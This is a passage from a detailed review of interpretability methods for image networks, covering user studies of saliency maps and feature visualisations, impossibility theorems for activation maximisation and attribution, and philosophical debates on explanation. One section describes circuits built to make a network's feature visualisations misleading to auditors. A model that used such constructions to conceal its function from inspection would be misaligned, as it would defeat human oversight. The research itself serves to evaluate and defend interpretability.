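VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods, MACO and DeepInversion. This is good evidence that people recognise what VITAL's pictures show. But participants didn't have to predict activations, so the results aren't comparable with the forced-choice accuracies. A rating of 4 has no chance level, and a picture can be easy to name even if it misrepresents the unit.

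The design of the second part also favours VITAL, because participants compare its pictures with the same kind of patches that it uses as references. A high rating confirms that the pictures resemble such patches, as intended, but not that they show what the unit responds to.

Görgün and colleagues also gave 42 participants a test with right and wrong answers. For nine hidden units of ResNet50, accuracy was 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. If each participant saw every unit once and the three methods were used equally often, each method received 126 answers, and participants gave eight more correct answers with VITAL than with MACO. The reported comparison covers only synthetic methods, so it doesn't show whether VITAL's pictures help people more than natural patches do.

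### Saliency maps and the network's output

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to test whether saliency maps help people predict a network's output. Participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, with or without maps, then predicted its output for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times. If the maps had been shown during the test, they might have given away the answer without teaching participants anything about the network.

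In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Half of the examples were misclassified animals, so recognising the animal did not help. The second task used two plant families whose leaves are hard for lay people to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confuses.

Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of people who studied with maps by that of people who studied without them. A ratio above 1 means the maps helped.

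| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that doesn't use the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion (which covers parts of the image and records the change in score) and SmoothGrad significantly improved accuracy for huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly improved accuracy. No map helped with the foxes.

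The maps probably failed with foxes because a map shows where to look but not which feature there matters. Marking the ears is not enough if both animals have ears and the network responds to their exact shape. This explanation fits the finding that maps were less useful when the marked areas of the two classes looked more alike. When a map marks the snow behind a wolf, the viewer has much less to work out.

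Deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. The deletion score is a poor measure of faithfulness, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. But an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If cows always stand on grass, as in Geirhos and colleagues' example, someone who wrongly believes that the unit detects cows will still predict its activation correctly. A map can also mark exactly the right pixels and still leave people unable to tell what the network detects in them.

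Explanations can also have uses other than prediction. For debugging, *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring how much an explanation increases the probability that people fix an error. The experiments with saliency maps and feature visualisations described here did not measure that. Colin and colleagues add that the most useful explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

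### Replacing the participants

Experiments with people soon become expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that using people more efficiently cut the estimated cost of comparing five methods for describing vision neurons from $108,000 to $720 without losing accuracy. Of the five, Linear Explanations did best.

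Researchers can also automate the judgement. According to Colin and colleagues' 2026 paper, Zimmermann and colleagues later replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look to people, and its results correlated with the human ones. Automation makes large comparisons possible, but the correlation raises the possibility that people do the original task by matching images by appearance, without forming any idea of what the unit responds to.

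Language models can also replace people in these experiments. Usually, one model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts this kind of score to images and checks it in a user study. Established measures for sparse autoencoders did not correlate with this score or with one another. Optimising one of them, such as how few features are active at once, therefore may not make the features easier for people to understand.

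Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead match features to concepts that people have already labelled in images. They check the matches with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature corresponds to a red wing, for example, its activation should change when only the wing's colour changes. This is a stricter test than choosing between two photographs that differ in many ways. They found that moderate numbers of features gave the best results, and that very large numbers could make the matches worse. The method is limited by its list of concepts, because it doesn't count a feature that people could easily understand if nobody has labelled the matching concept.

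## Mathematical proofs: what inspection can and cannot guarantee

The experiments with people cover only the units and networks the researchers tested. A proof can cover every function of a certain kind, including networks nobody has trained yet, but only if its assumptions hold. The main theorems about activation maximisation are negative. For sensitivity analysis, the negative results apply to only some methods, and one positive result supports the simplest method.

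### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f from pixel values between 0 and 1 to an activation between 0 and 1. They imagine an observer who has the results of a perfect search, which are the inputs with the lowest and highest activations and the activations themselves, f_min and f_max. The observer must use these results to predict f(x) for every other input. The theorems apply to any prediction method, whether a person studies the two images or a program processes them. The error is the largest gap between the prediction and f(x) over all inputs.

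Proposition 1 gives a baseline. An observer who always predicts the midpoint satisfies

|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

so the error is at most half the range. This prediction makes no use of the two images.

Theorem 1 covers black boxes, neural networks, piecewise linear functions and monotonic functions (those that never change direction). For any prediction method and any function f of one of these kinds, there is another function of the same kind, with the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs, for which the method's error is at least half the range. Therefore, no method of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error than always predicting the midpoint of the range.

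Two functions of a single input, f(x) = x^10 and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^10, show why. On the interval from 0 to 1, both increase from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1.

| x | f(x) = x^10 | g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.651 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.75 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.499 for both functions, and any prediction closer to f is further from g.

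Theorem 2 shows that even an easier task, saying whether f(x) is nearer to the maximum or the minimum, cannot be guaranteed. In the example, f is nearer to its maximum only above x = 0.93, whereas g is nearer to its maximum from x = 0.07. For any x between these values, the right answer depends on whether the observer is inspecting f or g.

The proof itself uses simpler functions. With the extremes at 0 and 1, they are max(0, 2x − 1) and min(1, 2x), which differ by the whole range at x = 0.5 and which a tiny network can compute. An observer who knew all the minima could tell these two apart, because max(0, 2x − 1) is zero for every x up to 0.5. Knowing all the extremes would not distinguish f(x) = x^10 from g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^10, which have only one minimum and one maximum each, and using this pair reduces the unavoidable error only from 0.5 to 0.499. The error is also large on average over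 all x. The mean of f is 0.09 and the mean of g is 0.91, so any prediction has an average error of at least 0.41 for one of them.

The argument also applies to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ a lot near those peaks. Replacing the optimised image with the photographs that most activate a unit therefore provides no guarantee either.

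### Knowledge that helps

The observer can do better with enough extra knowledge about f. The table lists the cases that Geirhos and colleagues worked out. A convex function's curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and a linear function here is a weighted sum plus a constant.

| What the observer knows about f | Error that no method can rule out | Can the observer tell which extreme f(x) is nearer? |
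|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that f is a neural network, piecewise linear or monotonic | Half the range | No |
| f is convex | A quarter of the range | No |
| f has a known limit on its slope | Half the range, unless the limit is low | Not in general, but a low limit can help |
| f is linear, with two or more inputs | Half the range for some positions of the extremes | Not always |
| f is linear with one input, or constant | None | Yes |

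Only the functions in the last row avoid this problem completely. Surprisingly, linear functions of two inputs don't. For example, 0.9x1 + 0.1(1 − x2) and 0.1x1 + 0.9(1 − x2) both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) they equal 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

This ambiguity arises because each input has to stay between 0 and 1, so the extremes lie at the corners of the square. If the search fixes the norm instead, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the best input for a linear unit is a scaled copy of its weights. The two examples then have different optima, and the observer can work out each function exactly. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation can remove the ambiguity for linear functions. But the units that researchers most want to visualise are in deeper layers and are far from linear.

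A low enough limit on the slope, by contrast, does bound the error. Suppose f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 with a slope of at most 1.5. Then f(0.5) must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so a prediction of 0.5 is off by at most 0.25. Once the limit reaches 2, f(0.5) can again be anything from 0 to 1. The limit for image networks is usually much higher. If changing every pixel by one grey level out of 255 can change a unit's output by half its range, the limit must be at least 127.

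The theorem also covers networks that minimise the error on some set of data, but the data can be chosen freely. The proof uses data whose average label at each input equals the value of the required function. Almost any network minimises the error on some set of data, so this condition doesn't bring the theorem much closer to networks trained on photographs.

The theory suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for 84 units of InceptionV1, using results from an earlier experiment with people. Participants did better with units whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and performance). The correlation weakened when the analysis included more steps, and another measure of linearity did not correlate with performance. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence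 preliminary.

### A circuit that hides what a unit does

Geirhos and colleagues also built a counterexample into a real network. They took two output units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for donuts, and added a small classifier E that returns 1 for photographs and 0 for images from the search, including unfinished ones. Three further units complete the circuit:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

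A = B + C

Here k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero, C equals F, and A responds to feathers. For an image from the search, E is 0, so C is zero, B equals D, and A responds to donuts. Maximising A therefore produces a picture of a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs. Such a network provably exists whenever the search never passes through an image that could be natural.

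Giving every unit in the last layer such a circuit reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs produce and respond only to the much higher levels that activation maximisation reaches. This made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

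An outside auditor therefore can't rely on feature visualisations from a developer who has something to hide. The circuits are weak evidence about honest developers' networks, because training is unlikely to produce this exact arrangement by accident. For ordinary networks, the relevant evidence is the similarity test, in which InceptionV1 processed visualisations and photographs differently through most of its layers.

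### Class scores and class probabilities

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a problem for saliency maps of class scores. The softmax turns the scores S_c into probabilities. If one adds the same function r(x) to every score, it cancels:

exp(S_c + r) / Σ exp(S_k + r) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k)

Adding the same function r of the input to every class score S_c leaves the softmax probabilities, the predictions and the training error unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each score from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇r, and r can be any function.

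Suppose a classifier has two classes with scores S_1 = 3x1 and S_2 = x2. Adding r = 5x2 − 3x1 to both scores gives 5x2 and 6x2 − 3x1, and leaves the probability of each class unchanged for every input. But the gradient of the score for class 1 changes from (3, 0) to (0, 5), so its saliency map marks only x2 instead of only x1. Activation maximisation for class 1 now ends at x2 = 1 instead of x1 = 1.

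*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a trained image classifier. The alteration strongly distorted heatmaps computed from the scores but left those computed from the probabilities unchanged.

The gradient of a score is still an exact fact about that part of the network, but it doesn't establish how the network classifies an input. The gradient of the difference between two classes' scores does show how the network tells them apart, and it is (3, −1) in both versions of the example. The gradient of a probability can also be used. The result doesn't apply directly to hidden units, because no softmax immediately follows them. It does apply to deletion tests that record class scores, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

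Score gradients in ordinary networks usually look sensible, although they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like. If all classes are equally common, one can read exp(S_c(x)), up to a constant factor, as the probability density of image x within class c. The gradient of the score then points towards more typical images of the class. To test this, they trained a network on small photographs with an extra loss term that brings the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. The extra term also reduced the network's accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

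If they are right, maximising a class score finds a peak of this implicit density. The resulting image would show what the network treats as a typical member of the class, which may not be what distinguishes that class from others. For example, a typical husky has four legs, but that doesn't distinguish it from a wolf.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods and integration-based ones, such as integrated gradients, localised better when they explained scores than when they explained probabilities, whereas the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities. So scores may still be informative in an unaltered network, even though someone could change them at will.

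### Attributions that have to add up

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the inputs add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever f is a sum of separate functions of each input, the value for each input depends only on that input's own function. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild conditions on f. So does SHAP, a widely used method that uses Shapley values to divide the same difference among the inputs. The proof covers the marginal version of SHAP but not the conditional one. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which each lack at least one of the two properties.

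The user in the theorem sees the value for one input and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when that input changes slightly. For example, one description might say that the output rises and the other that it falls. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer when the second is true. Both take the worst case over all models that fit the description. Theorem 3.3 states that

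specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the values can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of x, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of models can combine any local behaviour with straight lines further away. Large enough networks of units that compute max(0, s) meet the last condition.

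When a model has a single input, completeness alone forces that input's attribution to be f(x) minus the baseline output. With x = 2 and a baseline of 0, three different models get the same attribution.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Value from any complete method | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

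Models with the same attribution value can respond differently to small changes in the input. At x = 2, with a baseline of x = 0, the attribution value of x is 1 for x/2, min(x, 1) and min(2x, 3 − x). Raising x a little from 2 raises the output of the first, leaves that of the second unchanged and lowers that of the third. Models that behave identically near an input can also have different attribution values. Around x = 2, min(x, 1) behaves the same as a model that always returns 1, but their attribution values are 1 and 0.

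The value of 1 is correct for all three models as a contribution to the output, but it does not measure how the output responds to a change in the input. People do confuse the two. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy the two requirements, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes it as a result about complex functions with many linear pieces, although the models in the table have at most two. That paper has its own impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs,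 and a positive result for methods that assign values to groups of inputs instead of single inputs.

The problem also occurs outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models f(x) = ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and prove that for suitable baselines the value and the slope at x = 1 have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For instance, if n is 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the slope at 1 is 2a − 1 and the value is 0.36a − 1. The signs then differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens for 31% of the models.

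### What the gradient and repeated queries can establish

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with the gradient, which they prove succeeds when the question concerns a small enough neighbourhood of x. As printed, their proposition uses one neighbourhood for a whole class of models, but in the proof the neighbourhood depends on the model. This matters because a function that is flat at x but rises steeply just beyond it has the same gradient at x as a constant function. The proof does support the weaker claim that, for each model with a gradient at x, there is some neighbourhood in which the gradient answers the question correctly. The gradient alone doesn't show how large that neighbourhood is.

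In their experiments, they trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three collections of small images, then used several methods to predict what happens when one feature changes by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test is severe because it changes one pixel at a time, and few people use a saliency map to predict the effect of that. Still, the theorem's exemption of the gradient clearly doesn't make the gradient reliable for changes of a realistic size.

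Running the model on many changed inputs does come with a guarantee. Suppose the question is whether the output changes at all when one input varies over an interval of length δ, or changes by at least ε somewhere in it. Suppose also that the slope never exceeds L. If the output does change by ε somewhere, it can't return to its old value immediately, so it differs over a stretch of about 2ε/L. A random point in the interval hits that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ). After n random points, the probability of detecting the change is

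1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and a model that ignores the input never causes a false alarm. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 runs detect the change with a probability of 90%, and 44 runs with 99%.

This is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, with finite differences of many sizes. In practice, the user has to know L, but the limits one can prove for a large network are often far too high to be useful. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection probability above 90%, assuming L = 1, a 5% change in the pixels and a 1% change in the output. That is feasible for checking a specific suspicion about a few pixels, but not for a whole image.

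### From all functions to trained networks

The theorems about extremes and about complete methods rule out a guarantee over a whole class of functions. They don't establish how often a reading is wrong for the networks that people actually train, so they are consistent with the experiments in which participants predicted activations better than chance. As Geirhos and colleagues explain, a person can be right about a particular unit, even though the theorem implies that the same person would be wrong about some other function with the same visualisation. The theorem doesn't show that training ever produces this other function.

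They reply that the counterexamples are simple functions from large families, so there is no obvious reason to expect that training wouldn't produce them. They leave open how often it actually does, because answering that would require knowing which functions training on real data tends to produce. The reply has some force, but a function's simplicity alone doesn't show how often training produces it. Both x^10 and 1 − (1 − x)^10 are simple, and an observer who knew that training nearly always produces functions like x^10 could predict well from the extremes.

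The negative result for activation maximisation is also not specific to that method. If f can be any neural network of any size, then knowing its value at a million inputs guarantees nothing about its value at the next one, because some other network has the same values at all million inputs and a different value at the next. Testing a classifier on new photographs cannot meet this standard either, but it is useful because it gives a weaker guarantee, about the rate of errors on images from the same source.

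Descriptions of units can have the same weaker guarantee if researchers follow the advice of Geirhos and colleagues to use feature visualisation to explore and not to confirm. Someone who sees curves in a visualisation can write down which photographs should activate the unit, then check this on 1,000 new photographs chosen at random. The share of correct predictions will usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate for photographs of that kind. This check can miss rare or deliberately hidden responses. To address these, Geirhos and colleagues suggest either methods that don't rely on maximising activation or networks designed so that strong assumptions about their units hold.

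## Philosophical arguments: can inspection take the place of explanation?

A description of a unit that passes a check on 1,000 new photographs is well supported, but it may still not explain anything the network does. Whether it does depends on what an explanation has to contain, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that. The case for inspection as an alternative to explanation begins with an objection to surrogate models.

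### Rudin's objection to surrogates

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people in healthcare and criminal justice should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One of Rudin's reasons is that explanations "must be wrong", as quoted in a blog summary of the paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). A surrogate model that matched the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. Any other surrogate misdescribes the black box on some inputs, and the people who rely on the surrogate may not know which ones.

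The dilemma assumes that an explanation makes predictions in place of the model, which the results of inspection don't do. For example, the gradient of the toy network at (0.2, 0.4) is exactly (−1, 1). This result is simple and correct, but it doesn't make the network redundant because it covers so little of what the network does. The same is true of the statement that h2 is highest at (0, 1).

But Rudin also complains, in a passage quoted by Kästner and Crook in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, that explanation methods give too little detail to show what the black box is doing. A single slope or picture gives even less detail than a surrogate. Inspection also doesn't answer her main recommendation. If a readable model predicts equally well, using the black box is hard to justify, however carefully someone inspects it. The case for inspection is therefore strongest where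 readable models do worse. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, says many developers believe they do worse at image recognition and translation.

### When a result becomes a summary

The objection returns when people treat a narrow result as a summary of the model. At (0.5, 0.8) the gradient of the toy network is (1, 2). Someone might conclude that both inputs raise the score and that x2 counts twice as much. This extends the slopes to inputs where nobody has measured them. Written out, the conclusion is

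y ≈ 1.1 + (x1 − 0.5) + 2(x2 − 0.8) = x1 + 2x2 − 1

This summary is a linear surrogate, so it can be more or less faithful to the network. With a cut-off of 1, it agrees with the toy classifier on about 92% of the square, but its slopes are wrong on two thirds of the square. At (0.8, 0.1), it predicts 0, while the network returns 0.7. Rudin's objection applies in full, even though the gradient behind the summary was exact.

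People do something similar with a feature visualisation when they assume that inputs resembling the picture will activate the unit strongly. For h2, the picture is the point (0, 1). The input (0.3, 0.6) is 0.5 away from it and gives an activation of 0.3, while (0.6, 1) is 0.6 away but gives 0.4. With photographs, nobody has even defined "resembling". LIME prints coefficients that others can test, but a reader's impression of a picture is an unwritten surrogate, and two readers may form different ones.

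Mittelstadt argues that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. The same should hold for any summary based on a gradient or an image. Neither a gradient nor an image includes that information, so someone has to obtain it by running the model on other inputs.

### Partial and full explanations

One could call inspection results explanations even if they are narrow. Mittelstadt uses the philosopher Ruben's distinction between a full explanation, which includes every relevant factor, and a partial one, which leaves some out, perhaps because the audience already knows them or because nobody does. Mittelstadt considers most methods for explaining AI partial, since they report only some of the causes or simplify them. People rarely expect more than a partial explanation in everyday life. On this view, inspection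 supplies parts of an explanation rather than replacing it.

However, a true statement about a network helps explain an outcome only if it concerns something that made a difference to that outcome. The toy classifier outputs "yes" at both (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5). At (0.5, 0.8), removing h2 lowers y from 1.1 to 0.8 and changes the label to "no", so what h2 responds to is part of the explanation. At (0.8, 0.5), h2 is zero, so removing it changes nothing. A perfect feature visualisation of h2 would be the same in both cases, so it would not show which decisions depend on h2.

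Sensitivity analysis can do better when the question is narrow. Mittelstadt describes theories on which explanations are contrastive, meaning that they have to cite a causal difference that answers why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" for an applicant at (0.5, 0.8), where y is 1.1, and "no" for an applicant at (0.3, 0.8), where y is 0.9. The difference in x1 completely answers why their results differ, even though it leaves out the hidden units. It shows almost nothing about how the network turns x1 into a score.

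### What, why, how and where

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) proposes sorting such questions by the three levels at which, according to David Marr (1982), an information-processing system can be explained.

The computational level concerns what the system does and why. For Zednik, saying what it does means giving the function from inputs to outputs, for example which risk score a loan model returns for a certain income and address. Saying why means identifying the regularity in the world that the function tracks, such as a link between low income and missed payments. The algorithmic level concerns the steps the system takes to get from input to output, and the implementational level concerns where in the hardware those steps take place.

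Zednik also links each question to the people who need it answered. Operators who enter data mostly need to know what the system does. Regulators and people affected by a decision need to know why. Developers need to know how and sometimes where, because they have to change the system.

Zednik's own examples include heatmaps of relevant pixels and the identification of feature detectors. The last two columns of the table extend his scheme to the two inspection methods.

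| Question | Who mainly asks | Sensitivity analysis | Activation maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Operators | Answers it for the changes tested | Gives one extreme case, if the unit is an output |
| Why? | Regulators, people affected | Helps if the important inputs form something recognisable | Helps if the picture shows something recognisable |
| How? | Developers | Helps only when applied to hidden units | Suggests what a hidden unit might contribute |
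| Where? | Developers, sometimes others | No answer | No answer |

Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, that illustrates the condition in the second row. A network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. A heatmap that marked the clouds would show what the network had learned, but only because people recognise clouds. If a network tracks a subtle combination of features that has no name, a heatmap can be accurate and still not answer the question.

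Activation maximisation is also further from answering "how" than the table may suggest. For Zednik, a feature detector has to respond reliably when the feature is present, be the only part that responds in this way, and significantly influence the output. An image that strongly activates a unit doesn't establish any of these. Zednik's example of a good answer is a study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units associated with trees, and switching these units off removed the trees from the pictures. The evidence for influence came from this intervention, not just from looking at what the units respond to.

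### Parts and their organisation

Mechanist philosophers make this into a general argument. They hold that explaining a phenomenon requires identifying the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies three steps from the life sciences to neural networks. Decomposition breaks the system into parts or functions, localisation assigns each function to a part, and recomposition, which is optional, builds a model from the parts to see whether it behaves like the original. Rabiza lists activation maximisation as an aid to decomposition, and says that saliency methods alone may not provide a complete mechanistic explanation.

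The toy network shows why organisation matters. Its output is h1 + h2. Suppose another network has the same hidden units but returns h1 − h2. Inspecting the hidden units would reveal the same maxima and slopes in both networks. At (0.5, 0.8), though, the first network returns 1.1 and the second returns 0.5, so with a cut-off of 1 they give different labels. Knowing exactly what every hidden unit responds to is therefore not enough to predict the network's label.

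Kästner and Crook treat the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 as the model to follow. They write that sorting units by what they respond to was a useful starting point, but that the explanation also had to include the interactions between units. The researchers therefore traced the connections back to the input. Filters that respond to small striped patterns feed units for short lines, which feed units for longer lines and simple curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. They later set the weights by hand, which was a recomposition of the circuit.

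This is a strong argument against treating a collection of feature visualisations as an explanation, but a weaker one for the claim that only a mechanism can explain a network's behaviour. Kästner and Crook's other main example is CLIP, which handwritten labels can mislead. They point out that a heatmap marking the label wouldn't explain why CLIP relies on written words, whereas the discovery of units responding to both words and images made this behaviour easy to explain and predict. But that discovery was largely about what units respond to. Predicting that writing on an object could mislead CLIP didn't require knowing its full organisation, and a test on new images was enough to confirm the prediction.

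The mechanists' explanations are also incomplete. Rabiza acknowledges that a strict standard requires an explanation to include every relevant part and operation at every level, down to the physical machine, and that explanations of neural networks leave much of this out. He calls them "mechanism sketches", a term from earlier mechanists. The account of the curve circuit ends at the curve detectors, well before the output, so it doesn't explain why InceptionV1 labels a photograph as a clock. Inspection and mechanistic explanation therefore differ partly in degree, but the difference is still large, because researchers can use a sketch that includes connections to predict the effects of changing them.

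Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic research takes much more time, money and skill than applying a single method, and that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They want it to complement other methods, including inspection, rather than replace them.

### How much approximation is acceptable?

The most direct reply to the demand for complete or exact explanations comes from Fleisher. He reconstructs the objection to surrogates in three premises:

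1. The surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. It doesn't reproduce the black box's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third. Science uses models that deliberately misrepresent their subject and still help people understand it. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they didn't interact. It is a good approximation under many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. On the account he adopts, someone understands why a thing happens if they grasp information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. LIME can provide such information about a black box even though the black box isn't linear.

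He gives three benefits of deliberate misrepresentation. It makes a model simple enough to follow, it marks factors that make no important difference, and it focuses attention on one causal pattern among many. Inspection has the first and third benefits, because a partial derivative is simple and isolates one input by holding the others fixed.

The plain gradient lacks the second benefit. When the ideal gas law sets molecular interactions to zero, physicists can take this to mean that the interactions hardly matter under the conditions in question. A zero in a gradient doesn't justify the same conclusion, because a larger change to the input may still alter the output. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law fails, while someone who has only the gradient doesn't know how far from the input its slopes still hold. So Fleisher's argument shows that an approximation *can* provide understanding,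 but people have to test case by case whether a particular gradient or image does.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc methods, which people apply to a model after training, can produce scientific knowledge if researchers state the limits within which a result holds and check it empirically. Oh also replies to Rudin that a readable model only approximates the world, so anyone who accepts that imperfect fit has no reason in principle to reject an explanation because it fits a black box imperfectly.

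The comparison is fair up to a point, but explaining a black box adds a second source of error. Any model, readable or not, can be wrong about the world, and an explanation of a black box can also be wrong about the model. Someone who contests a decision needs to know what the model did. With a readable model, they can see this directly instead of relying on an explanation that may misdescribe it.

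Oh's case study has a related limit. Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue, and used several explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. The results suggested that islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues then measured these distances and confirmed the difference, controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

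This was a sound way to test a claim about diabetes, but it didn't test whether the network used the distance. Even a map that misrepresented the network could have drawn attention to a real difference in the tissue. To test whether the network used the distance, someone would have to change it in the images and record the output, or intervene on the hidden units. Oh makes clear that he is mainly interested in what models can teach people about the world. He also acknowledges that he relies on one case study, doesn't define how tight the limits have to be, and leaves ethical questions aside.

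### A developer and a person refused credit

How much these gaps matter depends on who uses the result. A developer looking for faults can treat a gradient or a feature visualisation, such as the dumbbells with arms, as a lead to test. A false lead wastes some time, but incomplete results are acceptable because the developer can complete them using the weights, the data and as many runs of the model as the budget allows.

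A person refused credit usually has none of this and can't check what the lender tells them. Fleisher points out that such a person is owed an explanation that is true and understandable. If the bank cites low income but the model refused the loan for another reason, the bank hasn't explained the decision, however plausible the reason sounds. Rabiza accepts that even revealing a network's inner workings may not make its outputs comprehensible to people without technical training.

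European law is now clearer about what such a person can demand. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that includes.

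The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The explanation is meant to let people challenge the decision effectively. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

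That suggestion describes a kind of sensitivity result, one that answers what Zednik calls a "what" question with facts about the person instead of the model's variables. But not every sensitivity result fits the description. Suppose the toy classifier decides on credit and outputs "no" for an applicant at (0.2, 0.4) because y is only 0.2. Four results for this applicant follow, with both inputs on the same scale.

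| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Raising x1 slightly lowers the score, and raising x2 slightly increases it |
| Quantitative Input Influence | A random x1 gives "yes" 20% of the time, and a random x2 gives "yes" 10% of the time |
| Change to one input | "Yes" if x1 is above 0.8, or if x2 is above 0.9 |
| Smallest change to both inputs | "Yes" just beyond (0.4, 0.8) |

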